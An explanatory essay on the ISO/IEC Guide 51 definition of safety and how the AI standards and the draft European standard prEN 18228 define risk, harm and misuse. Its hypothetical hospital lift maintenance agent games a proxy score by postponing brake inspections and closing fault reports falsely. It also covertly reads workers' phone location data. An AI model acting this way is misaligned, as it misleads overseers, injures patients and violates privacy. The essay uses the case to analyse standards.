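# Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk: the ISO/IEC Guide 51 definition applied to AI

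## What Guide 51 says and how its terms fit together

ISO/IEC Guide 51 explains how to write about safety in international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both federations of national standards bodies, publish it jointly. The IEC handles electrical and electronic engineering, and ISO handles the other fields. The current third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It also defines "risk" and "tolerable risk", and these definitions ultimately depend on its definition of "harm".

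### Who the Guide is for

The ISO/IEC drafting rules describe a guide, as distinct from a standard, as a publication that gives rules or advice about standardisation itself. In the first part of their directives, ISO/IEC (2026) reserve the writing of guides for policy committees, groups under the management boards and joint coordination groups, rather than the technical committees that write standards. For the 2014 edition of Guide 51, ISO's committee on consumer policy and the IEC's advisory committee on safety formed a joint working group. Guides are voluntary unless a management board makes them mandatory in whole or in part. The IEC's board has allowed for this. A note in the IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), which supplements Guide 51 for settings where people and machines work together, explains that "shall"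 in such guides binds every IEC committee whose work falls within their scope.

Guide 51 is therefore written for committees that draft standards. Its introduction lists designers, manufacturers and regulators as others who may find it useful, but manufacturers usually encounter it through a standard based on it. In 1994, for example, ISO's lift committee asked a working group for a method of analysis based on Guide 51. The group produced a provisional specification, ISO's *Lifts (elevators), escalators and passenger conveyors* (2000). A full standard followed, ISO's *Lifts (elevators), escalators and moving walks* (2009), which copies the definitions of harm, hazard and risk from the Guide's second edition and adds a procedure for scoring risks. ISO has a replacement at the committee-draft stage. A lift maker who follows the 2009 standard is applying Guide 51, even without reading it. The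 standard is binding only where a law or contract refers to it.

Clause 6.1 of the Guide lets the committee choose how much of the hazard assessment to leave to the manufacturer. The committee can assess specific, known hazards itself and set requirements in the standard, such as a maximum width for a gap. Or it can leave the assessment to the standard's readers, who then have to look for the hazards in their own products.

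### From harm to safety

Take a hospital lift with a worn brake. The brake should hold the car still at each floor while porters wheel beds in and out.

The 2014 edition defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A patient's crushed leg and a wrecked bed both count as harm.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. The definition is loose enough that two engineers could name different hazards in the same lift. One might name the car, because it is heavy and moves past people, while the other might name the brake. ISO's lift standard includes both hazards that are inherent in how a lift functions, such as the moving car, and hazards that come from the failure of a component. In this example the worn brake is the hazard.

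A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. A porter who has a bed halfway into a lift with a worn brake is in a hazardous situation. When nobody is near the lift, the brake is just as worn, but no person is exposed to the hazard.

A *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm, such as the brake slipping and the lift car sinking away from the floor with its doors open. The 1999 edition had a narrower term, "harmful event", for an occurrence in which harm did result. Under the present wording, the slip counts as a hazardous event even if the porter pulls the bed clear in time, so the term includes near misses.

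*Risk* is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under Clause 5, that probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The general risk management standard, ISO 31000, instead defines risk in terms of objectives.

Some invented figures show how these elements interact. Suppose porters take beds over the threshold a hundred times a day, for ten seconds each time. A bed is then in the doorway for 1,000 of the day's 86,400 seconds, or 1.16 percent of the time. Suppose also that the brake slips on average once in five years, at a random moment, and that the porter gets the patient clear half the time. The expected number of injuries is then 0.2 × 0.0116 × 0.5 a year, or roughly one every 860 years.

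That multiplication assumes that slips are no more likely when a bed is in the doorway than at any other time, which is probably false, because a brake is most likely to give way when a heavy load rolls on. If every slip happened at that moment, the same brake would injure someone about once in ten years. Guide 51 gives no formula for the probability. It calls it "a function of" the three elements and leaves the choice of function to whoever does the assessment.

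*Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. Cost and suitability for purpose are among the factors that determine it. *Safety* is freedom from any risk above that level. A lift that is safe in this sense can still injure a patient, because some risk, which the Guide calls *residual risk*, always remains after measures are taken to reduce it.

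Deciding that something is safe involves two kinds of work, which the first edition of Guide 51 distinguished more explicitly than the current one does. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) called the evaluation of risk "an empirical scientific activity". Judging safety meant assessing whether the risk is acceptable, and this depended partly on the society doing the judging. A brake can therefore become unsafe without changing. When better brakes come on the market, people expect more, and the tolerable level of risk can drop below the risk that the old brake poses.

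### The five-step procedure

Clause 6.1 puts the terms to work in a fixed order. For the hospital lift it would go as follows.

1. Identify the likely users and anyone else the product affects. That means patients, porters, visitors and the mechanic who works on top of the car. The Guide asks for particular attention to vulnerable consumers, people at greater risk because of age or physical or mental condition, for example. A sedated patient cannot jump clear.
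2. Identify the intended use and assess the *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but which predictable human behaviour can bring about. Porters wedge doors open. Visitors squeeze in beside a bed.
3. Identify each hazard, with the hazardous situations and events that go with it, at every stage from installation through operation, maintenance and repair to disposal.
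4. Estimate the risk from each hazard to each group of users, and evaluate it. Comparison with similar products can help.
5. If the risk is not tolerable, reduce it until it is. Changes to the design come first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users.

Identifying hazards and estimating risk together make up *risk analysis*. Comparing the estimated risk with the tolerable level is *risk evaluation*, and *risk assessment* covers both. The process is iterative, partly because a measure against one risk can create another. For example, a stronger brake that stops the car too sharply might throw a standing passenger to the floor. The 1999 edition listed six steps, with the estimate and the judgement of tolerability further apart. The 2014 edition made the judgement part of the fourth step.

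An assessor who misses a hazard at the third step will not estimate its risk at the fourth or reduce it at the fifth, unless something prompts them to return to the list.

### Three wordings of one definition

The wording of the definition of safety has changed twice. In 1990 it read "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase borrowed from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a general vocabulary of standardisation. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) dropped "of harm", which was redundant because the definition of risk already included harm. The 2014 edition replaced "unacceptable".

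| Edition | Safety | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" | physical injury, or damage to health or property | probable rate at which a hazard causes harm, and the severity of the harm |
| 1999 | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | as in 1990, with damage to the environment added | probability of harm combined with its severity |
| 2014 | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | as in 1999, without the word "physical" | as in 1999 |

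The last change almost certainly did not alter the meaning. The 1999 edition defined "tolerable risk" but used "unacceptable" in its definition of safety. The 2014 definition uses the defined term, and a note states that the Guide treats "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms. The new definition of safety is not among the eight main changes listed in the 2014 foreword. The sister guide for medical devices, ISO/IEC's *Guide to the development and inclusion of aspects of safety* (2019), took many of its terms from the 2014 text but still defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk".

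The note on synonyms matters because other fields distinguish "tolerable" from "acceptable". Britain's Health and Safety Executive (1992) wrote in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* that "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'". In its account, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it stands. Radiation protection has a similar scheme. Billarand (2021), in *ISO/IEC Standard 53-940 Guide 51*, compared the Guide's synonyms with a 1991 model in which tolerable risk is a separate band between the unacceptable and the acceptable. Without the note, a reader trained in that scheme would think the 2014 wording had loosened the definition, because a risk in the middle band is tolerable but not yet acceptable, and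 so would have failed the 1999 test but would pass the 2014 one.

The changes to the definition of "harm" matter more, because safety covers only risks of harm. Since 1999, a product that poisons a river has been a safety matter even if nobody falls ill. The effect of removing "physical" in 2014 is harder to judge. The older definitions already included damage to health, which could cover mental illness, so the change widens "injury" and perhaps little else.

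The 2014 wording is still in force. ISO/IEC confirmed the edition in November 2019 and opened another periodic review on 15 October 2024. That review also ended in confirmation, on 14 July 2025, according to Serbia's national standards body. Under the current directives, confirming a document means finding that it remains valid and requires no change. A confirmation can now stand for up to twelve years, though the responsible body can propose a revision sooner.

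### "Safe" as an adjective

Clause 4 of the Guide describes "safe" as the state of being "protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". The public often takes the word to mean protected from all hazards, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding.

Guide 51 also advises drafters against using "safety" and "safe" as descriptive adjectives where they add no information, since readers may take them as a promise that there is no risk. It recommends naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet", or "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". The 1999 edition was blunter, advising against the adjectives because they convey nothing useful. Under either version, "safe AI" is a poor label because it doesn't say what the system protects people from.

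The word "recognized" in clause 4 is hard to reconcile with the definition of safety in clause 3, which does not mention recognition. Suppose the brake also has a hairline crack that nobody has found. If the crack pushes the risk above the tolerable level, the lift is not safe under clause 3. It may well be safe under clause 4, since the crack is not a recognized hazard. ISO/IEC do not resolve this conflict. The most sensible reading is probably that clause 3 defines safety and clause 4 describes what anyone can claim about it, since risk analysis is defined as using "available information". The difference is small for lifts, because engineers have a long record of accidents to learn from, but it is larger for products whose hazards nobody has catalogued.

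### The maintenance agent

Now suppose the hospital hands the lift's maintenance schedule to an AI agent, a software system that carries out a task by taking actions itself. The agent reads fault reports, books mechanics, orders parts and closes reports. Its developer wanted it to keep the lift sound. Because soundness is hard to measure, the developer trained the agent using a score that was easier to calculate, the number of open fault reports. The agent learned to keep that number low.

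Most of the time this makes no difference, since the surest way to close a report is to fix the fault. It does matter for something like a brake inspection, which the agent keeps postponing because it is likely to find wear and so open a new report. When a porter reports that the car stops unevenly, the agent books a visit and closes the report the same day, whether or not the mechanic ever comes. As a result, few faults are listed as open even though the brake is still wearing.

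Guide 51 has no term for what has gone wrong with the agent, so we need two more terms. A *goal* is the outcome that an AI system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied situations. Saying that a system has a goal does not imply that it is conscious. One postponed inspection would not show a goal, since the mechanics might have been busy. We would have to vary the circumstances and check whether the agent still puts off inspections when mechanics are idle, and whether it books them promptly when they cannot produce a new report. If its behaviour keeps leading to a short list, and leads to a sound lift only where that also shortens the list, the short list is its goal.

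A system is *misaligned* when it has a goal that differs from the one its developer or user meant it to have. Misalignment depends on somebody's intention, so an engineer could not establish it by examining the system alone. The same system would not be misaligned in a hospital that wanted only a tidy list. A system can also be misaligned even when every part of it works as built.

Most of the lift example carries over unchanged. The bed on the threshold is the same hazardous situation, and the slipping brake is the same hazardous event with the same possible injuries. The agent changes the probability. The lift standard has a worked example of a component that lasts eight years in a lift meant to run for twenty. If such a component could fail up to three times in the life of the lift, assessors following the standard score the probability of an unsafe condition as "occasional". If a programme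 exists to replace the component in time, the score improves to "remote" or "improbable", depending on how reliable the component and the programme are. In this hospital the agent runs the replacement programme. A team that sees the programme documented and enters "remote" has based its estimate on the agent's goal, probably without having examined that goal.

The maintenance records would not correct the mistake. Guide 51 and the ISO lift standard both warn that a clean accident history does not by itself show that a risk is low. An ordinary lift may have a thin record because few accidents happened or because people did not report them. This agent's behaviour tends to produce a thin record of faults, and the better it performs by its own measure, the less an assessor can learn about the brake from the record. At the third step, the assessor has to name each hazard that arises in maintenance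 and can easily list the worn brake, but it is less obvious what to list for the agent.

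## Two definitions of risk in the ISO/IEC AI standards

An assessor of the maintenance agent will find "risk" used in two senses in the AI standards. Safety engineers use the Guide 51 definition, the probability of harm combined with its severity (*harm-based risk*). People who manage organisations more often use the ISO 31000 definition, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (*objective-based risk*). Notes to that definition add that an effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad, and that objectives can be of different kinds and apply at different levels.

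A harm-based risk requires a person, property or an environment that could be harmed, whereas an objective-based risk requires somebody with an objective. Under ISO 31000, the chance that the hospital lift will carry more beds an hour than its managers planned for is a welcome risk. Guide 51 does not count it as a risk because it involves no harm.

### One document with both definitions

Both definitions appear in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The report is for engineers who want to put AI inside these systems, use AI to design them, or use conventional protective systems to guard AI-controlled equipment.

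Entry 3.3 of the report gives the harm-based definition from IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard on functional safety, under the label "functional safety risk". Entry 3.4 gives the objective-based definition from ISO 31000 under the label "organizational risk". A note to entry 3.4 describes the ISO 31000 wording as "the core definition of risk" and explains that the report needs a second, discipline-specific definition because it deals with risks of harm. Clause 5.1 states that both definitions are valid for AI, but that from there on "risk" has only its functional safety meaning.

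The note gives one reason why TR 5469 prints a definition of risk and then sets it aside two clauses later. There is probably also a more practical reason. TR 5469 adopts every term in ISO/IEC 22989, the basic AI vocabulary, which defines risk in the ISO 31000 way. Without the labels, TR 5469 would have had two conflicting definitions of risk in force. ISO had already allowed for this kind of solution. The introduction to its *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2022) says the vocabulary is for "risks faced by organizations" and that the terms of a particular discipline may need to replace it.

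The report's other safety terms follow Guide 51 closely, with two differences. Its definition of harm still includes the phrase "physical injury", although Guide 51 dropped the word "physical" in 2014. Clause 5.1 also describes tolerable risk as the level people accept given the current state of the art, whereas Guide 51 refers to the current values of society. An engineer could read "state of the art" to mean that a risk is tolerable once nobody knows how to reduce it further, which is not the Guide 51 definition. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is identical to the report, so it contains the same differences.

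### What the other AI standards define

TR 5469 is unusual among the AI standards in having a full set of safety terms. Members of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, wrote it. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, by a working group of the same subcommittee, shows which SC 42 documents define which terms. It is undated, but the drafts it covers suggest it was made in 2022. It lists a definition of risk for ISO/IEC 22989, taken from ISO 31000, but none for safety, harm or hazard. ISO/IEC 22989 does mention safety in a note that lists it with reliability, privacy and others as characteristics of trustworthiness.

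ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), published as ISO/IEC 22989, also defines several terms by reference to goals. A task is an action required to achieve a specific goal, and planning means composing a workflow that aims at one. An autonomous system can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. SC 42 therefore has a standard term for an AI system that changes its own goal, but its basic vocabulary does not define the harm that might follow.

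Amendments under way will probably not fill this gap. The first, on generative AI, went out for comment in 2025, and Slovenia's standards institute published the draft (SIST, 2025). It adds definitions of terms such as "large language model" and "prompt", and a short passage on AI alignment, the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations. The passage describes "safety alignment" as a subset of alignment that puts safeguards into the system and its use. None of the new definitions covers safety, so readers have to decide for themselves what the safeguards are for. The enquiry closed in November 2025, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) gives March 2027 as the European publication date. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology*, but this project notice from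 the German standards institute gives no details of the amendment's content.

An earlier SC 42 document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), or TR 24028, did define safety. It copies its definitions of safety, harm and hazard from Guide 51 but takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000. Its definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", refers to its definition of risk, so safety becomes freedom from an intolerable effect of uncertainty on objectives. On that reading, a budget overrun could make an AI system unsafe, while an injury could do so only if it affected someone's objectives.

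This was almost certainly an accident of compiling the glossary from existing entries, because elsewhere TR 24028 treats safety as a matter of harm. The report also uses "harm" more broadly than it defines it, including harm to organisations in its definition of "threat" and harm to people's rights and freedoms in a passage on safety engineering. The SC 42 matrix marks the TR 24028 definitions as early working definitions that are now deprecated. ISO/IEC 22989 provides a replacement definition for risk, but not for safety, harm or hazard.

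The two standards that organisations are most likely to use for managing AI follow ISO 31000 or stay close to it. ISO/IEC 23894, which Europe adopted as CEN's *Information technology* (2024), guides organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, and builds directly on ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. It uses the short definition of risk common to ISO's management standards, "effect of uncertainty".

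That leaves ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), or TS 5723, a glossary for information technology in general, which defines safety without mentioning risk.

| Document | Risk | Safety | Harm and hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | both definitions; only the harm-based one in use after clause 5.1 | Guide 51 wording | defined, after IEC 61508 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | objective-based | mentioned, not defined | not defined |
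| Draft Amendment 1 to ISO/IEC 22989 | no new definition | "safety alignment" described, safety not defined | no new definition |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | objective-based | no definition of its own | no definition of its own |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "effect of uncertainty" | not defined | not defined |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | objective-based | Guide 51 wording, with a cross-reference to objective-based risk | defined, after Guide 51 |
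| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | no part in the definition of safety | defined by dangerous states | no part in the definition of safety |

### A definition of safety without risk

For TS 5723, ISO/IEC collected existing definitions from ISO and IEC vocabularies and, where they found several for one term, chose those that best suited the context. They did not choose Guide 51's definition of safety. TS 5723 instead defines a safe system as one that does not, "under defined conditions", lead to "a state in which human life ...". SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online handbook of systems engineering, traces the wording back to a 1998 standard on software integrity. NIST, the US standards institute, quotes it from TS 5723 to explain "safe" in its AI Risk Management Framework.

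An assessor who follows Guide 51 compares the risk with a tolerable level. The TS 5723 definition includes no probability, severity or tolerable level. Taken strictly, it is harder to meet. If society tolerates one injury every 860 years, a hospital lift with that record is safe under Guide 51. But if the brake ever slips with a bed in the doorway, the patient is in danger, even if the porter pulls the bed clear, and the lift fails the TS 5723 test.

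The phrase "under defined conditions" makes the test even easier to pass, and possibly far too easy. Under Guide 51, the assessor considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, whereas TS 5723 leaves the conditions to whoever defines them. Suppose the lift's manufacturer defines them as normal use of a lift that is serviced on schedule. Once the maintenance agent starts to postpone inspections, the lift is outside those conditions, and a slipping brake no longer counts against its safety. Setting such limits is legitimate, since every machine needs some, but the definition covers only what happens within them, and the agent's behaviour determines whether the lift stays there.

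Nobody seems likely to reconcile the two definitions soon. The working group behind TS 5723 has a draft of a broader standard on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC 31303, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) reports that the group has decided to set up a subgroup on gaps in vocabulary between the group's own projects. However, the group's remit excludes the specialised documents of subcommittees such as SC 42.

### Medical devices and road vehicles

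Standards for particular industries are more consistent. Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, which uses the harm-based definition of risk. In June 2026, ISO published TS 24971-2, a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, although ISO 14971 itself still covers them. Most current AI agents run on large language models, so a manufacturer that built something like the maintenance agent into a ventilator would have to follow ISO 14971 without this guidance.

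ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, also uses a harm-based definition of risk. FAME's *Risk* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy for automated driving, confirms this. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a program that doesn't follow its specification.

ISO 21448, the standard on *safety of the intended functionality*, deals with hazards that remain when nothing malfunctions. Its 2019 forerunner defined this kind of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to "functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality" or to reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to *Safety of the intended functionality* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI. "Unreasonable" here means roughly the same as "not tolerable" in Guide 51.

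Some cars brake automatically when a camera detects a pedestrian. If the camera's cable fails and the car hits someone, that is a malfunction. But the car can also hit someone while working exactly as designed, because its camera cannot detect a person in dark clothes against a low sun. ISO 21448 treats that collision as a safety problem caused by a functional insufficiency, in this case a limit on what the camera can do. A functional insufficiency can also be a fault in the specification, such as omitting what the car should do about a fallen tree. Either kind causes harm only when some circumstance on the road, which the standard calls a triggering condition, exposes it.

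TR 5469 refers readers to ISO 21448 for this kind of limitation. It also names ISO 21448 as a standard with content on AI, unlike the mature functional safety standards, which do not deal with AI and in some cases forbid its use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers both faults and inadequate outputs in AI components in cars.

The maintenance agent's behaviour is easier to describe in the terms of ISO 21448 than as a malfunction, because no component is broken. The problem is in the specification, since the developer specified a short list when the hospital needed a lift in sound condition. The triggering condition is an inspection that is likely to reveal wear.

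Functional safety has long dealt with design mistakes, under the name of *systematic failure*. In TR 5469 this means a failure with a definite cause that only a change to the design, procedures, documentation or something similar can remove. A badly chosen training score is such a cause if somebody wrote down that the agent must keep the lift sound, because the agent has then failed to meet a requirement. If the only written requirement was a low number of open reports, the agent has met it and there is no failure to analyse. ISO 21448 is useful in that second case because it lets the assessor find fault with the requirement itself.

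Even so, the fit is imperfect. Engineers can often correct an insufficiency with a more capable system. A better camera would see the pedestrian, but a more capable maintenance agent with the same goal would probably keep the list even shorter while the brake continued to wear.

### The maintenance agent under each definition

Suppose the hospital pays a contractor to look after its lifts, and the contractor runs the agent. In the earlier example, the brake slipped once every five years, always as a heavy bed rolled on, and injured someone about once every ten years. Suppose the postponed inspections make slips four times as frequent, or 0.8 a year. Half of them cause an injury, so there are 0.4 injuries a year, or one every two and a half years.

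For harm-based risk, the assessor completes the estimate by adding the severity of the injuries. The estimate doesn't depend on who runs the agent, what the contract requires or who pays afterwards. A visitor's broken leg counts as much as an employee's. The hospital may also pay for visits that no mechanic made, and the records may mislead its managers. These effects are not injuries or damage to property or the environment, so the estimate includes them only as possible causes of such harm.

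An assessor using the objective-based definition of risk in ISO 31000 must first decide whose objectives to use, because the definition does not specify this. In practice they are usually those of the organisation carrying out the assessment, which fits ISO's description of its vocabulary as one for risks that organisations face. Neither a patient on a trolley nor the agent is an organisation, and the agent's goal of a short list is not an objective in the ISO 31000 sense.

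One of the contractor's objectives is presumably to make money. Say it owes the hospital £1,000 for every month that ends with more than five faults open. Before it used the agent, that happened six times a year and cost £6,000. With the agent it never happens. Each injury costs the contractor £5,000, the part of a claim that its insurance does not cover. The agent causes an extra 0.3 injuries a year, at an expected cost of £1,500. The contractor is therefore £4,500 a year better off.

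The contractor's risk manager could record the agent as an improvement and still be applying the definition correctly, even though patients and visitors suffer four times as many injuries. They have no contract with the company and may never have heard of it, and their injuries appear in its assessment only as an insurance cost.

The hospital would reach a different answer from the same facts if somebody there noticed what was behind the clean records. Its objectives surely include not injuring patients, so the agent has a bad effect on those objectives.

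Defenders of ISO 31000 would say that this is a criticism of the contractor and not of the definition, and they have a case. An organisation can adopt the safety of strangers as an objective, and the law often requires it to. In TR 24028, risk management on the ISO 31000 model includes identifying stakeholders, whose range can be especially broad for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. NIST adapts the ISO 31000 definition but measures negative risk by the magnitude and likelihood of harm, including harm to individuals, communities and society as well as to organisations. A contractor that worked in this way would count every injury that counts as harm under Guide 51, as well as the wasted money and misleading records.

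But each of these remedies adds something that the definition leaves open. The organisation, or someone with power over it, has to include the interests of strangers among its objectives and decide how much weight to give them. And because an effect can be positive, a gain on one objective can offset an injury under another within a single assessment. Guide 51 also permits trade-offs, since cost and usefulness help determine which risks are tolerable. But the assessor considers these only after estimating the risk to everyone exposed, so the possible injuries are recorded before anyone weighs them against the savings.

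Some definitions leave the organisation less choice about whose risks to count. The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, describes safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the units under consideration, which covers risks to patients and visitors but not the contractor's penalties. CEN's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management*, specifies that a provider must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

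## How the European draft standard on AI risk rewrites harm and misuse

CEN's draft, prEN 18228, supports the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Many of the Act's duties fall on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or an AI safety component in a lift. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. When the European Commission asked for standards to accompany the Act, it explained that if a high-risk system conforms to a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

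The Act defines risk in terms of harm, almost exactly as Guide 51 does, but it does not define harm. The drafting committee, which CEN runs jointly with its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, therefore had to supply a definition, and it considerably changed the one in Guide 51.

### Status and dates

The committee finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which covers the committee's work. The enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, began on 7 May 2026. From 11 September to 11 November, Germany collected comments on CEN's German and English text. The catalogue entry lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date.

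A vote in favour could put the text into force with its flaws uncorrected. CEN and CENELEC explained in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a positive enquiry would let them skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. But a companion draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The revised text came out in October, when it was the only published standard among those written for the Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

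The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. If CEN publishes the standard as forecast, providers will have it for about eight months before the first date.

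The process has also drawn criticism from the EU's ombudswoman, who asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She has pointed out that CEN and CENELEC must make discretionary choices about how much protection people get, as well as technical ones. How the standard defines harm is one of those discretionary choices.

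### Whose risks count

Under its scope clause, the draft is not for "managing risk faced by organizations". ISO describes the purpose of its own risk vocabulary in nearly the same words, so the committee was almost certainly distancing itself from ISO 31000. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee had declined that year to develop the risk standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. The Act requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which fall mostly on people outside the provider's organisation.

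This determines whose losses the contractor with the maintenance agent should count. The estimate should include the extra 0.3 injuries a year but not the £6,000 in avoided penalties.

In February 2026, ETUC described the standard as covering risks to health, safety and rights with possible effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", and noted that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope clause in the May draft leaves out organisations, markets and society, so an AI system that destabilises a market falls under the draft only if it can also harm somebody's health or rights.

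### The definitions side by side

| Term | Guide 51 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | injury or damage to the health of a person or group, or interference with fundamental rights |
| Hazard | potential source of harm | same wording, with notes on cyber threats |
| Hazardous situation | people, property or the environment exposed to a hazard | same |
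| Risk | probability of harm combined with its severity | same, with a shorter note on probability |
| Tolerable risk | level that society accepts in a given context | same, with "acceptable risk" as the first term |
| Safety | freedom from risk which is not tolerable | protection from harm from the use of the AI system |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | use the supplier did not intend, resulting from predictable human behaviour | use outside the intended purpose, resulting from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems |

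Under the two new notes on hazards, cyber threats and vulnerabilities can cause a hazard, and a cyber threat can itself be one. An assessment could therefore list someone's plan to break into the lift's controls as a hazard, alongside the worn brake. This has some bearing on whether an AI system's goal can be a hazard.

The draft's note on probability omits the hazardous event, one of the three elements in Guide 51, although CEN cites the Guide as the source and marks no change. In the hospital lift example, the note would cover the bed in the doorway and the porter's reflexes but not the slipping brake. Assessors will surely include the slip anyway, probably as part of what the draft calls a "risk scenario", a term Guide 51 does not use.

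Removing property and the environment from the definition of harm has larger effects. A poisoned river now counts only when it can lead to injury, ill health or interference with rights.

Damage to some property may still count as harm because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects ownership. If the lift crushes a patient's own wheelchair, an assessor could argue that this interferes with the patient's right to property. CEN defines fundamental rights as belonging to human beings, so a wrecked hospital bed, which belongs to an institution, would count only if losing it could hurt a patient. Even the argument about the wheelchair is doubtful, since the Charter mainly binds public authorities and lawyers might not regard an accident as interference with a right.

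The committee did not apply the change throughout the glossary. The draft copies the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property or the environment, and adds a cross-reference to its own definition of harm. Read literally, the entry refers to serious injury to the health of property. The intended meaning is clear enough, but a provider is left with one list of harms for assessing risk and another for classifying serious incidents. A warehouse fire that hurts nobody could be a serious incident, even though the provider did not have to count damage to the building as harm when it assessed the risk.

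The draft also redefines "safety". A note states that product safety standards use the word to mean the absence of unacceptable risk, while the draft uses it to mean protection from harm from the use of the AI system. The reason is probably the Act's phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". If safety had its Guide 51 meaning there, a risk to safety would be a risk to freedom from unacceptable risk. The new meaning avoids this circularity but includes no acceptable level of risk, which appears only in the acceptability criteria that each provider must set. Because harm now includes interference with rights, a lift that secretly records conversations is unsafe under the literal wording of the note, even if it is mechanically sound.

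### Harm without damage

CEN defines interference as "impairment of the protection provided", and a note adds that interference need not involve any detriment, material or otherwise. Reading someone's private information without consent interferes with their right to privacy even if it has no further consequences. The person does not have to know about the interference, and the draft gives covert surveillance as an example.

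Suppose the maintenance agent starts to read the location records of 400 hospital workers' phones because knowing who is near the lift helps it predict fault reports. Nobody asked it to do this, nobody notices, and it does nothing else with the data. This counts as 400 harms under the draft but none under Guide 51, since no person is injured and no property is damaged.

These harms are difficult to find because the people affected are unaware of them. A patient with a broken leg complains, and the complaint enters the accident history that later estimates depend on. Workers who do not know that software is tracking them file no complaints, so a provider would have to look for the interference in the system's logs or design.

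### Probability and severity of a rights violation

Probability works reasonably well for accidental interference. A hospital can estimate how often a badly secured database will leak, much as it estimates how often a brake will slip. But the agent reads all 400 records every day, so the probability of interference is one and the risk depends entirely on severity. Exposure and avoidance, the two elements left in the draft's note, add nothing, because every worker with a phone is exposed and workers can't avoid interference they don't know about.

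An assessor can be certain of the facts but unsure how the law applies to them. Suppose the hospital's lawyers think there is a 20 percent chance that a court would find interference with privacy. The 400 workers are all in the same position, so the court would find either 400 interferences or none. Multiplying 400 by 0.2 gives 80 expected interferences, which is not a possible outcome. The 20 percent measures the lawyers' doubt about the law, whereas a brake's failure rate describes the brake, so an assessor who enters both numbers in the same column is likely to mislead readers.

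Severity is easier to apply, at least as a ranking. CEN notes that it need not be a number, and an annex discusses how to assess the extent of an interference. An assessor might ask how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. Human rights specialists already work this way. According to ETUC, a December 2025 guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Denmark's national human rights institute recommends structured deliberation, with the affected people taking part, on the severity and likelihood of negative impacts. Such deliberation can conclude that constant tracking is worse than a single lookup, but it offers no obvious way to weigh any number of lookups against a physical injury such as a broken leg.

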